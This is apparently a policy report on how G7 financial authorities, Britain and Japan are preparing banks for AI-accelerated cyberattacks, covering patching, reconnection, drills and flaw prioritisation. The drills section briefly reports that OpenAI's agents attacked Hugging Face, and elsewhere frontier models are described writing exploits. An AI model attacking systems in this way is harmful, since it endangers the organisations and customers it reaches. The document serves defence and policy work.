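Ransomware makes a victim's systems or data unusable until the victim pays. Japan's Ministry of Finance announced the G7's ransomware guide and the revised supplier guide on 21 October 2022 (*G7 Fundamental Elements of Ransomware Resilience and Third Party Cyber Risk Management*, 2022). The G7 (2022) lists "slow or incomplete vulnerability patching on critical assets" among the weaknesses that let attackers in. It generally discourages paying the ransom, partly because payment does not guarantee that the victim will recover its data.

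The best defence in the guide is a good backup. Attackers may infect backups long before they reveal themselves, so the G7 suggests keeping copies for longer, storing some offline and using systems that stop anyone altering or deleting them. It also wants institutions to practise restoring their data, since large restorations often go wrong.

This advice is still useful because a bank can restore its systems from a clean backup however the attacker got in. But a backup does not stop an attacker from publishing stolen data. The restored system also keeps the original flaw until the bank patches it, so an attacker with an automated exploit could break in again within hours.

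The G7 also warned that incident response companies may be in short supply if many institutions need them at once, and suggested identifying alternatives in advance. AI makes such a shortage more likely if it lets attackers hit many targets at the same time. A backup company would not help much if every bank had chosen the same one.

### Responding together

The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 Fundamental Elements of Collective Cyber Incident Response and Recovery* addresses who should coordinate when an attack affects several institutions. It is dated September 2025, but the U.S. Department of the Treasury released it on 3 December.

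The group's ten elements describe how authorities, financial firms and important suppliers can create, use and maintain a standing arrangement for severe incidents. Members decide which incidents it covers, what should activate it and who takes part. A large membership includes more of the people needed, but a small one can move faster and keep secrets better. Members also agree on how to speak to the public, so that one bank's statement does not alarm another's customers. They prepare other ways to communicate in case an attack disables their usual ones, and they rehearse. The G7's *G-7 Fundamental Elements of Cyber Exercise Programmes* (2020) gives advice on planning rehearsals over several years.

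This preparation becomes more important as attacks speed up, because there is no time to look for phone numbers or negotiate confidentiality rules once payments have stopped. The guide's main limitation is its focus on incidents, meaning events that have already harmed a system or its data. A dangerous flaw that nobody has exploited may not activate the arrangement, even though coordination could prevent the most damage at that stage. The guide lets members choose their own thresholds, so they could include such flaws. It also encourages them to exchange intelligence on the effects of new technologies, which is its closest reference to AI.

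### Cutting off a firm and reconnecting it

When attackers get into a bank, other organisations may cut their links to it to protect themselves, and then have to decide when it is safe to reconnect. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice* divides reconnection into phases. The attacked organisation works out what happened, repairs its systems and gives its clients evidence that the systems are safe. The clients then reconnect, and normal business resumes.

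The evidence usually includes an attestation, which is a declaration signed by the person responsible for security or operations. It can cover how the attackers got in, what they affected, what the organisation has fixed and what it still has to do. An independent security company may check the work. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) published the framework in July 2025 and described it as adaptable rather than prescriptive.

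On 31 July 2026, ten weeks after the Paris communiqué, the G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice Technical Annex* (2026) added a "Phase 0" covering disconnection. The first version started with an organisation that was already cut off. A client can switch off the systems that exchange data with the attacked organisation, withdraw its access, or stop sending or receiving transactions. It might cut the payment link but keep email. In an emergency the client's security staff may disconnect, but its business managers would normally decide when to reconnect.

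The annex also describes how to restore connections carefully. The two sides send low-value test payments, ideally in a test system first and then in the live system outside working hours. Links to the most important partners are restored first, under closer monitoring than usual.

The annex does not mention AI, but its options for partial disconnection suit fast attacks because a bank can choose the smallest disconnection that will work and prepare it in advance. AI poses more of a problem for the attestation, which can show that an organisation has closed the route the attackers used, though an AI model might find another the following week. Clients may therefore need continued monitoring more than an attestation.

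### An invented case of a shared flaw

In a hypothetical case, a Canadian bank runs a frontier model on a payment program that banks in Italy and Japan also use. The model finds a flaw that lets an outsider redirect a payment to another account, and it writes a working exploit.

The Canadian bank tells the program's maker about the flaw the same day. This fits the 2016 elements, in which the G7 asked institutions to share information on vulnerabilities, but those elements contain no procedure for disclosing a flaw. The bank must decide for itself whether to warn its supervisor and the other banks before a patch exists. Each additional recipient could leak the information, but banks that aren't warned cannot prepare. If the supervisor does learn of the flaw, the guide on collective response suggests confidentiality labels that would limit how far others may pass the news. None of the guides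 covers how to decide whether to send it to Rome and Tokyo. People who find software flaws usually keep them secret for 90 days, but that is an industry convention, not a G7 rule.

The maker issues a patch on the sixth day. The supplier guide helps because a bank with a good inventory knows where it uses the program. The Canadian bank finishes installing the patch two days later. The Japanese bank discovers on the twelfth day that a subcontractor runs the program on its behalf, which a fuller inventory would have shown. The Italian bank is still testing the patch.

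The ransomware guide includes a warning against slow patching, but no G7 guide has a deadline for installing patches or a way to coordinate this across countries. National authorities can fill some of this gap. British authorities warned in May that firms would have to patch faster because of frontier models, according to Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI*.

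On the fifteenth day, criminals who have used AI to turn the patch into an exploit get into the Italian bank and redirect payments. Other banks consult the July annex on the disconnection phase. The Canadian bank stops accepting payments from the Italian bank but keeps its email link. Dozens of other banks cut every connection to the Italian bank within an hour.

Each decision is reasonable for the bank that makes it, but together they leave the Italian bank unable to pay or receive money. The Dubai Financial Services Authority paper warns that defensive actions that protect one institution can amplify disruption across many. The annex helps each bank make its own choice but includes no way to limit the combined effect. It also gives no advice on the Japanese bank, which attackers have not touched but which still runs the unpatched program through its subcontractor. Others have to guess whether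 to cut it off as a precaution.

The guide on collective response applies from the moment of the attack. If the three countries have already set up and linked their response arrangements, their authorities and banks can agree on what to tell the public and which payments to protect, and might also discourage unnecessary disconnections. If they have not, they cannot use the guide to create those arrangements the same day. The authorities could still use the Cyber Expert Group's contacts, but the banks and the software's maker would need another channel.

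The Italian bank installs the patch, restores its records from a clean backup and works out which payments the criminals altered. An outside company checks its systems, and its head of security signs an attestation. Canadian and Japanese banks then exchange small test payments with it before returning to normal. The group's guidance covers this step best, since the reconnection framework and its annex deal with nearly all of it. But the attestation only shows that the Italian bank is safe to reconnect to. It gives the bank no assurance about its partners, some of which may not have installed the patch.

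The guidance thus becomes more detailed as the damage gets worse. It is most useful after the fifteenth day, whereas a frontier model has its greatest effect in the first two weeks. This pattern was reasonable when the texts were written, because finding and exploiting a flaw then took skilled people weeks. The group could now fill the gaps with a procedure for disclosing shared flaws, target times for urgent patches, and advice on when banks should not disconnect.

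### How far banks and authorities use the guidance

The group's guides contain no figures on how many banks or authorities follow them. Individual examples, such as the insurance supervisors' draft that Lyndon Nelson described in 2018, suggest some influence but do not show how widely the guides are followed.

The G7's framework for reconnection drew heavily on industry work. Its appendix lists the texts the group used. Britain's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group had issued its own framework in March 2023, and SIFMA, an American securities industry association, followed that November. The Options Clearing Corporation, which clears US options trades, requires an attestation and a checklist before a firm reconnects. A firm that signs an attestation may therefore be obeying its clearing house rather than following the G7. Because firms had already worked with similar procedures, the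 G7 text is more practical, but it is also harder to credit it with any change.

Some of the guides' aims also appear in binding rules. The G7 Cyber Expert Group cites EU and UK laws that let authorities designate critical technology suppliers for the financial sector. These laws address the dependence on shared suppliers that the G7 has raised since 2016, but this overlap alone does not show that the guidance inspired them.

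It is hard to know what lesson to draw from Mythos without figures on how many banks had followed the existing advice. If banks had followed it and were still exposed, they need better guidance. If many had never kept an inventory or tested their backups, another G7 document would help them less than having a supervisor check that they do both.

### The quantum roadmap and whether AI could have one

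The group has gone beyond general principles in one area, suggesting dates for the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Sufficiently advanced quantum computers could break much of the encryption that protects payments and customer data. The US Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group Releases Roadmap for Coordinating the Transition* (2026) announced a plan for the move on 12 January 2026, and the British government published the plan's text the next day.

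The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Advancing a Coordinated Roadmap for the Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) has six phases, which may overlap:

| Phase | Financial institutions | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness and preparation | Brief executives and map critical systems and data | Understand the risk and explain it |
| Discovery and inventory | List where they and their suppliers use encryption | Assess how ready the sector is |
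| Risk assessment and planning | Plan separately for critical and less critical functions | Guide institutions and talk to other countries |
| Migration | Replace encryption, starting with priority functions | Monitor progress and remove obstacles |
| Testing | Test the new systems and hold joint exercises | Include quantum risks in rules where appropriate |
| Validation and monitoring | Keep checking and adopt new standards | Adapt policy as the threat changes |

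The group suggests 2035 as the overall target for moving to quantum-resistant encryption, and 2030 to 2032 for the most critical systems. It calls the timing "non-authoritative", and institutions can set their own dates. Nobody knows when a powerful enough quantum computer will exist, but institutions have reason to start early because attackers can copy encrypted data now and read it once one does. The group noted that many organisations had already begun pilot projects, and it did not want the roadmap to slow them. Canada negotiated a separate G7 Cybersecurity Working Group statement on the same move, which gives technical managers practical guidance.

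A copy of this plan would not work for frontier AI, because patching never finishes the way a move to new encryption does, and because AI capabilities change much faster. In February, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that pace continued, the length would grow more than thirtyfold during a plan lasting just two years, and a description of the threat written in the first year would be out of date by the second.

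However, parts of the method would carry over, because both problems require an inventory, attention to suppliers and a decision about what to fix first. The group also recommends "cryptographic agility", the ability to replace one form of encryption with another as threats change. The AI equivalent would be the ability to install urgent patches quickly without stopping payments.

A roadmap for AI could therefore set targets for what a bank can do instead of a deadline. It might suggest how many hours a bank should take to find every copy of a flawed component, patch a critical system or restore its payment records. The targets could tighten whenever government tests showed that models had reached a new level of capability. This would also provide the trigger for action that the September 2025 statement lacked.

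The targets would have to leave time for testing and allow temporary protections, such as isolating a flawed system until the patch is ready. They would also need frequent revision. The group took from September to December 2025 to release a finished guide. That is too slow for revising targets, but the group meets about five times a year and could review a short list of numbers at each meeting.

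## Joint exercises and the drills planned on AI attacks

The Cyber Expert Group can find some of the gaps in its guidance through exercises. It periodically runs a cross-border coordination exercise for the G7's financial authorities. The latest ended on 18 May 2026, the day the ministers' talks opened in Paris. In October the ministers also agreed to hold drills on AI attacks.

### What a coordination exercise tests

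The organisers of such an exercise invent an incident and tell the participants about it in stages. Suppose a large British bank finds that it cannot send payments. The Bank of England hears first, and has to decide whether to call the authorities in Washington, Tokyo and Frankfurt at once or wait until it understands the problem. Its staff also have to know whom to call in each city and have their phone numbers in case email is down. An hour later the organisers might add that a Japanese bank has the same problem.

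The authorities then have to decide what to share. A supervisor holds confidential information about its banks and may need its lawyers' approval before passing any of it abroad. If approval takes a day, it is better to find that out in an exercise than during an attack. The authorities also practise agreeing on what to tell the public. If one central bank says the danger has passed while another is telling banks to cut their connections, customers will not know which to believe.

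### The exercises up to May 2026

The group's earlier exercises include one it planned for 2019, in which a single giant bank is disabled, and one that finance ministers joined in November 2021.

A 2024 exercise was meant to improve how the authorities "coordinate and communicate" during a major cross-border incident, according to *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026), the G7 Cyber Expert Group's announcement of the latest exercise. The announcement does not describe what went wrong in 2024. Something evidently needed work, because the 2026 exercise tested "key improvements" to incident response, recovery and crisis communication that the group had identified in earlier simulations and workshops.

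The 2026 scenario was a large cyberattack across all the G7 jurisdictions. Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities took part over more than one session. The group did not disclose how many authorities participated, how the fictional attackers got in or what they damaged. It listed no banks, technology suppliers or national cybersecurity agencies among the participants.

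This scenario is harder than the 2019 scenario in at least one way. Authorities can give their full attention to a single bank in trouble in another country, but when every country is under attack, each authority is busy at home and has less time to help the others. A frontier model that could attack many banks at once would create the same problem, so the exercise may have been useful preparation even if AI had no part in it.

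None of the published accounts mentions AI in the scenario. The American, Canadian and Japanese versions share almost all their text, and each mentions AI only in the title of the September 2025 statement, which appears in a list of the group's recent publications. The exercise ended less than six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, so the organisers had probably written most of the scenario before the announcement. They could have added an AI element late without disclosing it.

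The versions differ mainly in whom they quote. In the Bank of Canada's version (2026), Governor Tiff Macklem said that exercises let countries "test and align" their preparations with partners at home and abroad. Canada's finance minister, Champagne, thought they improved information sharing among financial authorities. In the group's own version, Clare Lombardelli, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, pointed out that the financial system's technologies are international too.

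All these officials were praising their own institutions' work, and the group's claim to have "successfully concluded" the exercise is little help to outsiders. A good exercise exposes failures. The group published none, and it has reason not to, since a list of the authorities' weak points would help attackers. But outsiders can't tell whether authorities that were slow to call each other in 2024 were any faster in 2026.

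The group announced one concrete result, a long-term strategy to hold exercises more often and more consistently. The last two were two years apart. The announcement does not include a calendar or a target number, so it is unclear how often the group plans to hold them. Even one a year would help, because officials change jobs and contact lists go out of date. Annual exercises would also let the organisers include recent models in their scenarios, since an exercise written in early 2024 could not have included anything like Mythos.

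### The plan announced in October 2026

The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met again in Bangkok on 15 October, during the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank. The next day Katayama, Japan's finance minister, told a press conference that the G7 would hold tabletop exercises on the risks of AI, in which participants talk through their decisions in an invented incident without touching live systems. She called the decision a big step forward, according to *片山財務相、バンコクのG20に「ほぼ全員が本人出席、意味あった」 第2次補正は「予断持てず」* (春夏冬, 2026), which draws on the Japanese finance ministry's summary.

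Katayama told reporters that the ministers approved the idea after their deputies had discussed it. Reuters published the remarks, and *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026) relayed them to Swedish readers. An official at the Japanese finance ministry added that the drills would simulate AI-driven attacks and test how financial authorities respond. The authorities would use the results to check their procedures and revise their crisis manuals.

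Private financial institutions might take part in some of the drills, depending on the scenario. The G7's financial authorities are to write the scenarios themselves, according to *Большая семерка устраивает учения против боевых нейросетей, пока банкиры спешно переписывают инструкции*, an article on a Russian security news site (Antipov, 2026). Antipov and Colliander both relied on Reuters, so neither account independently confirms the other.

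As in May, the details came mostly from Japan. Katayama's account of the Paris talks turned out to be firmer than the communiqué, so some caution is warranted here. On 18 October, three days after the Bangkok meeting, the Japanese finance ministry's page for G20 meetings still had no statement from it. But Katayama is not the only source for the idea, as the Financial Times also reported that the ministers were working on a plan for simulations.

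The Financial Times described the plan differently, according to a summary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The Financial Times reported that the ministers wanted "simulated AI attacks" on the largest banks, and that the exercises could become an equivalent of the capital stress tests that regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis. In those tests, a supervisor estimates how much capital each bank would have left after a severe recession, and a bank left with too little may have to raise money.

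A tabletop drill does not produce such a figure. If the Japanese official's description is right, the drills will mainly test the authorities, and banks will join only when a scenario needs them. Nobody has promised a public ranking of how well banks resist AI, though a reader of the Financial Times version could expect one.

The plan had no dates, and the Ukrainian site InternetUA noted on 17 October that the length of the drills and the scenarios had not been published either. No report of a completed drill seems to have appeared by early December. One could have taken place privately, since the authorities did not publish their account of the May exercise until July.

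It is also unclear whether the Cyber Expert Group will run the drills, since none of the reports names it as the organiser. It is the obvious choice because it already runs the G7's financial cyber exercises and has just adopted a strategy for holding more of them. But the ministers' deputies, who brought them the idea, could give the job to another group or to the country holding the presidency. If the Cyber Expert Group does run the drills, they would be its most visible work on frontier AI since the Paris communiqué.

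### What a drill can show

Tabletop drills are a good way to find gaps in contacts and authority. An official in Rome might discover that the person listed for Ottawa left a year ago. A supervisor might find that it can warn foreign counterparts about an attack but has no clear legal basis for telling them about an unpatched flaw. Two authorities might each assume that the other will speak to a supplier both countries use. Such problems are inexpensive to fix, and a drill requires little more than the participants' time.

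A drill can also show that a written plan does not work. The group's guide on collective response, released in December 2025, lets members choose what should activate their joint arrangements. If participants argue at length over whether an unexploited flaw should do so, they know which part of their plan to revise. The promise to revise crisis manuals is therefore the most useful part of the October plan.

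A tabletop drill can't show whether a bank's systems would withstand an attack, because participants only discuss what would happen. They may assume that the bank can restore its records from a backup by evening, without knowing that the backup is corrupt. The bank would find that out only by trying to restore it. Similarly, finding out whether an AI model can get past a bank's monitoring requires a penetration test.

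Inspections can find problems that a discussion would miss. In May, Sweden's financial supervisor examined 50 banks, insurers, payment firms and trading venues and found that many did not meet the EU's rules on digital resilience, as Colliander reported. Some had gaps in their plans for continuity, crises and recovery. At the end of September, it began a closer review of how firms protect themselves against advanced AI models, which includes site visits. Sweden is not a G7 member, but banks in G7 countries may have similar gaps.

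Drills can also create false confidence. Participants know that it is a drill, have cleared their diaries and receive clear, consistent information from the organisers. In a real attack, it may take the victim hours to understand what has happened, as Lyndon Nelson, then the group's co-chair, warned in 2018. Organisers can make drills more realistic by starting without warning, giving participants contradictory reports, or leaving out the person who usually knows what to do.

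### What an AI scenario should change

If the organisers reuse an old scenario and only relabel the attackers as "AI attackers", the authorities will learn little they could not have learned in May. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) wrote that AI gives attackers more "precision, speed, and scale". Speed and scale matter most for a drill because they change the decisions that participants face.

To reflect the scale of AI attacks, a drill could open with a list of sixty serious flaws in software that banks in several countries share, with patches for only twenty of them. Participants would have to choose what to fix first. Katayama told Jiji Press in the summer that the G7 would discuss criteria for such choices, and a drill would be a practical way to test them. Japan might first want to protect systems that prevent a run on deposits, while another country might prioritize payments between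 banks. The two countries could then ask the same supplier for different repairs.

Faster attacks leave authorities less time to decide how to respond. According to Colliander, the IMF found that in over 70% of cases in 2026, software suppliers had barely managed to close a flaw before someone exploited it. Organisers could give participants two hours for a decision that normally takes a day of calls. If an authority cannot get a minister's approval in that time, it needs permission in advance to act alone, for example to advise banks to isolate a flawed system. Only governments can decide whether to give that permission, and this may be the most important question for an AI drill.

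The scenario should also begin before anyone has been harmed, which is the period the group's guidance covers least. The whole first session of a drill could take place between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack, when the authorities have to decide how widely to share details that could leak.

The drills would need to include AI developers, or at least people playing their role. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, there was no criminal to arrest or negotiate with. If agents like these reached a bank, the authorities would want to call the developer at once, but they might not have its contact details. Halfway through a drill, the organisers could also cut off access to a model that the defenders were using, as the US government in effect did in June when it restricted Mythos 5. The official who could restore access would work for the Commerce Department,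 which is not a member of the Cyber Expert Group.

Public messages would also become harder to control. Attackers could release a convincing fake video of a central bank governor announcing that several banks will not open on Monday. The authorities would then have to prove that their denial was real, preferably by a method they had agreed on beforehand.

The scenario should also include stolen data, because it may be a more common problem than stopped payments. Attacks on large South Korean banks, including Shinhan Bank and KB Kookmin Bank, exposed the personal data of at least 140,000 people, and the hackers reportedly used advanced AI tools, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily, cited by Colliander. The tools are not named, so the case does not prove that hackers used a frontier model to break into a bank, but it gives organisers a real event on which to base the scenario.

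South Korea is not in the G7, which raises the question of which countries to invite. The Dutch finance minister, Eelco Heinen, complained in Bangkok that only a few countries own the technology while the whole world could suffer from it, Kommersant reported. A drill with only G7 members would be easier to keep secret but would leave out countries whose banks exchange payments with G7 banks every day.

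### What the group has published since May 2026

The group's known public output since the Paris meeting is short:

| Date in 2026 | What the group made public | What it contains on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| July | The announcement of the exercise that ended on 18 May, including the long-term exercise strategy | Nothing, apart from the title of the 2025 statement on AI |
| 31 July | The technical annex to its framework for reconnecting to a firm after an attack | Nothing |
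| Early August | A Japanese translation of the exercise announcement, issued by Japan's Financial Services Agency | The same as the original |

*G7 サイバー・エキスパート・グループによる 2026 年クロスボーダー協調演習実施* (2026), from Japan's Financial Services Agency, lists the group's main recent publications. The newest is the January roadmap on quantum computers. The list includes no risk map and no set of best practices on frontier AI. The "best practice" in the annex's title refers to reconnection.

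Two other texts could be mistaken for the Cyber Expert Group's work. The statement ANSSI published on 27 May, which covers AI, came from the separate G7 Cybersecurity Working Group. The October plan for drills came from the ministers and governors.

The group may have worked on a map without publishing it. In May the ministers described the extra efforts as already under way. The group's guide on collective response took about three months to come out, so a document finished this autumn might still be unpublished.

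A detailed risk map may never be suitable for publication, because attackers could use it. But banks need to see best practices to follow them. The group could circulate these privately through supervisors, though small banks and those outside the G7 would probably see them last. After more than six months, the missing best practices are therefore a better reason for doubt than the missing map.

### US plans for the group

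The United States takes over the G7 presidency from France in January 2027. When the U.S. Department of the Treasury announced the results of the May exercise, Francis Brooke, then performing the duties of deputy Treasury secretary, said of the handover that the Treasury looked forward to "deepening practical cooperation" through the group and to a more secure and resilient global financial system. He did not mention AI, name a project or give a date.

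Brooke's use of the word "practical" may mean more exercises and fewer documents, which would fit the new strategy, but one adjective in a press release is weak evidence. Brooke also made the comment in July, three months before the ministers agreed on the AI drills. If the drills start in January or later, the United States will be chairing the G7 by then.

Holding the presidency while the Treasury co-chairs the group would make it easier for Washington to set the date and scope of the drills. No other member could more easily bring in AI developers or the officials who control access to their models.

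## Countermeasures in the United Kingdom and Japan

The Cyber Expert Group has published no best practices on frontier AI, but authorities in two G7 countries have issued detailed advice. British authorities published theirs on 15 May 2026, shortly before the Paris meeting of 18–19 May, and Japan's Financial Services Agency followed on 22 May. Both want banks to fix flaws faster, and both had to deal with the possibility that a bank may receive more patches than it can safely install.

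### The British joint statement

HM Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in a joint statement that the cyber capabilities of current frontier models "are already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and do so faster, at greater scale and at lower cost. They cited no tests, and the AI Security Institute's April results only partly support the claim because the simulated networks had no defenders. The law firm Baker McKenzie softened the claim for its clients in *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026), writing that models "may already exceed" skilled people.

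The authorities asked for action in five areas, beginning with governance. Boards and senior managers should understand the risks well enough to set a strategy and oversee the staff who manage them. Spending plans should take account of old systems that their makers no longer support with patches. Firms should also consider whether they have suitable insurance.

Firms should be able to rank and repair vulnerabilities "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale", with automation where appropriate. The third area is suppliers. A firm should know which outside programs, code libraries and services, including open-source software, are part of its network, and be ready to repair large numbers of flaws that others find in them.

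The authorities want firms to protect themselves by controlling access, securing their networks and guarding their data, so that an attacker using a frontier model can reach less. They also say firms should consider AI-based defences, since human analysts may be too slow against an automated attack. They give the least detail on response and recovery. They say firms should recover from disruption quickly, and refer them to a collection of effective practices from October 2025, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos.

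The statement created no new duties. The authorities wrote in a footnote that they did not intend "to introduce new expectations" and were reinforcing existing messages. British financial firms already have to follow rules on operational resilience, the ability to keep important services running through a disruption. Baker McKenzie interprets the statement as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply those rules to frontier AI. A bank that was slow to install urgent patches might struggle to persuade its supervisor that it was complying with the existing rules.

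The statement also gives no repair times. Britain's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group came closer in early June, when it warned that repairs that now take weeks might have to be done in days, and in some cases hours, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). FIN's *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026) reports that firms should set their own targets according to risk and agree on emergency repair procedures in advance. They should also plan to patch many connected systems at once.

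The FCA later asked firms how they were using the new models and published their answers in *Frontier AI cyber resilience*. Firms reported finding flaws faster than they could deal with them. Even where experts rejected a large share of a model's findings, enough real flaws could remain to put pressure on the staff who repair them. Firms also thought the choice of model mattered less than the tools, controls and people around it. The review is mainly for small and medium-sized firms, and its reading list refers them to the Cyber Expert Group's 2025 statement on AI.

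### Japan's working group

Japan first convened regulators and banks. On 24 April, the Financial Services Agency hosted a meeting with the governor of the Bank of Japan, the National Cybersecurity Office, the Tokyo Stock Exchange and the country's three largest banks. Katayama proposed a working group that "one might call a Japanese version of Project Glasswing", according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). Unlike Glasswing, which gives its members a model, the working group gave them only a forum for discussion. Japan was seeking access to Mythos separately, through Washington. The banks still wanted the forum because each could learn only so much about the threat alone.

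Katayama announced the group's launch on 12 May, and it first met two days later. Its chair is Osamu Terai, the chief information security officer of Mizuho Financial Group. The group was to discuss how to handle newly discovered vulnerabilities, defend against attacks, and plan for threats that nobody can fully contain, according to Okasaka's *Japan’s bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats* (2026). The agency was also considering sharing information with authorities in the United States and elsewhere.

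The Financial Services Agency, which acts as secretariat, lists 36 participants: six financial institutions, twelve technology companies, fourteen industry associations and related bodies, and four public bodies. The technology companies include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as well as IT service providers such as Fujitsu and NTT Data. Bankers can therefore ask a developer what its model can do and ask a supplier how quickly it could install patches. The associations also represent regional banks and credit cooperatives, which have fewer experts of their own.

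The group keeps its discussions confidential, but its main result is public. Eight days after the group's first meeting, the Financial Services Agency asked financial institutions to carry out nine measures within about a month, as a general guide. An executive director of the Bank of Japan co-signed the Japanese original of the request.

The Financial Services Agency's *Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions in Response to Changes in Threat* (2026) starts by making frontier AI a matter for top executives, who should then choose which services and systems to protect first, especially those that customers reach over the internet, such as online banking. Staff should check what software those systems contain, close unused network connections, delete unneeded administrator accounts and install overdue patches. Institutions should also move people from other projects to help with patching.

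The Japanese agency gives more practical attention to suppliers than the British statement does. Many Japanese institutions pay outside companies to maintain their systems, so a bank could receive an urgent patch on Friday evening and have nobody to install it until Monday. The agency wants banks to check that their contracts cover nights and holidays. It also wants them to ask whether a supplier has enough staff to patch many customers' systems at once and, if not, to decide what to postpone.

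The remaining measures are ranking flaws, protecting systems that the bank cannot patch yet, preparing for shutdowns and sharing information with other institutions. One way to protect an unpatched system is a "virtual patch", a filter that blocks traffic that exploits a particular flaw. The filter cannot block traffic that reaches the system by another route, and a new variant of the attack may get past it.

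The agency went further on shutdowns than the British authorities had in May. It asked executives to consider switching off important services themselves if the danger becomes too great, and to set criteria for doing so in advance. The chair of Japan's banking lobby warned in June that banks might have to suspend cash machines and online banking, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026). In a September interview with the business magazine Toyo Keizai, the working group's chair also discussed shutting down systems as a defence.

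The agency described all nine measures as a stopgap until institutions could automate more of the work. On 9 October the Financial Services Agency issued a further notice on strengthening cybersecurity.

### The wider package and the planned drills

On 18 May, while Katayama was in Paris, the Japanese government adopted Project YATA-Shield, a package for critical infrastructure in 15 sectors, including finance, telecommunications and medicine. Jiji Press' *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that under the package the government will collect and analyse information on cyber threats for infrastructure operators, train specialists and work with foreign governments and AI companies. Finance was to go first, followed by other sectors, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*.

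The government also asked, but did not require, software companies to remove more flaws before releasing a product and to write and deliver patches quickly afterwards.

Infrastructure operators face somewhat more pressure. In the National Cybersecurity Office's *AI 性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (2026), a joint alert issued the same day, the authorities wrote that they would check whether operators were carrying out basic security measures. The office has since drafted common guidelines for infrastructure sectors. According to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, a research centre at George Mason University, the office warns in them that even networks with no internet connection are "not necessarily safe" and urges companies to prepare to recover from successful attacks.

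Katayama told Jiji Press in July that the Financial Services Agency was considering drills using advanced AI models at financial institutions. The agency would consult the National Cybersecurity Office, and the financial sector might hold such drills before other industries. She gave no date. Unlike the G7's planned tabletop drills, a drill with a real model could show whether a bank's staff notice an intrusion. The bank would want to run it on a copy of its systems in case the model behaved unexpectedly.

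### Which flaws to fix first

In the same interview, Katayama argued that banks must choose which flaws to fix first, and said the G7 would discuss criteria for choosing. Her examples of critical areas, such as measures against deposit outflows, are bank functions rather than types of software flaw. A bank following her advice would therefore rank its functions first, then look for dangerous flaws in the systems that support them. The agency's May request follows the same order.

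Many banks have instead relied on a standard severity score from 0 to 10 and on whether anyone has published an exploit. The Financial Services Agency warned that attackers increasingly use flaws with low scores and that frontier AI would probably accelerate this. British firms told the FCA that frontier models can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. For example, one flaw might reveal the names of a bank's administrators, and another might let anyone who knows a name reset that person's password. Each could get a modest score, but together they would let an attacker take over the system.

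The order in which a bank fixes software flaws matters when it can't fix them all. Suppose a bank learns of 100 confirmed flaws a week, each with a patch, but can safely test and install only 60 patches in that time. Twenty of the 100 flaws are dangerous because an attacker could use them to stop payments or empty accounts. The backlog grows by 40 flaws a week whatever the order, but it will contain none of the dangerous ones if the bank fixes those first.

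| What the bank fixes first | Flaws waiting after ten weeks | Dangerous flaws among them |
|---|---|---|
| The oldest flaws | 400 | 80 |
| Flaws with high severity scores | 400 | 40 |
| Flaws that could do this bank the most harm | 400 | 0 |

If the bank fixes flaws in the order they arrive, a fifth of the backlog is dangerous, the same share as among new flaws. For the second row, suppose that 50 of the 100 flaws have high scores, including 15 of the dangerous ones. The bank fixes all 50 and then ten of the others, one of which is dangerous on average. That leaves four dangerous flaws unfixed each week, or 40 after ten weeks. A bank that ranks flaws by harm fixes all 20 dangerous ones every week and uses its remaining capacity to fix 40 lesser ones.

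Fixing flaws in the best order, with the dangerous ones first, can even make the backlog grow faster. If the dangerous flaws are in complicated payment systems and their patches need twice as much testing, those 20 patches take up the time of 40 ordinary ones. The bank then fixes only 40 flaws a week, and 600 are waiting after ten weeks. None of the 600 is dangerous, but a board that looked only at the total would think the bank was doing worse.

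The bank can shrink the backlog only by installing more patches or needing fewer of them. Suppose 50 of the 80 lesser flaws each week are in old programs that nobody needs. If the bank in the last row of the table removes those programs after ten weeks, about 250 of its 400 waiting flaws disappear with them. Only 50 new flaws a week then need patches, so the bank can clear the other 150 in fifteen weeks. A real bank would probably find fewer programs it could do without, but any it removed would no longer need patches, so the agency's advice to clean up old systems belongs in a plan for faster patching.

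The calculation assumes that the bank knows which 20 flaws are dangerous, which is hard to determine. AI can help rank them, but firms told the FCA that they still rely on specialists to confirm findings and set priorities. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has a simpler rule for an expected "patch wave", a rush of updates across many products. It recommends starting with devices exposed to the internet and working inwards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. A bank can apply this rule quickly, but it is less useful against an attacker already inside the network.

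### Whether hurried patching causes outages

Faster patching carries a risk, because a faulty patch can cause an outage. The Japanese agency acknowledges this risk. It suggests that banks consider narrowing their tests, and warns executives that system failures may become more frequent as a result. The British authorities want firms to repair flaws faster "while mitigating the operational risks from doing so", but do not explain how.

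Waiting to install a patch has also become riskier, because an exploit may appear almost as soon as the patch does. Even a bank that ranks its software flaws perfectly is exposed while it tests the most urgent patches. Executives therefore have to compare the risk of waiting with the risk of installing a patch before it is fully tested, and the answer may differ for each kind of patch.

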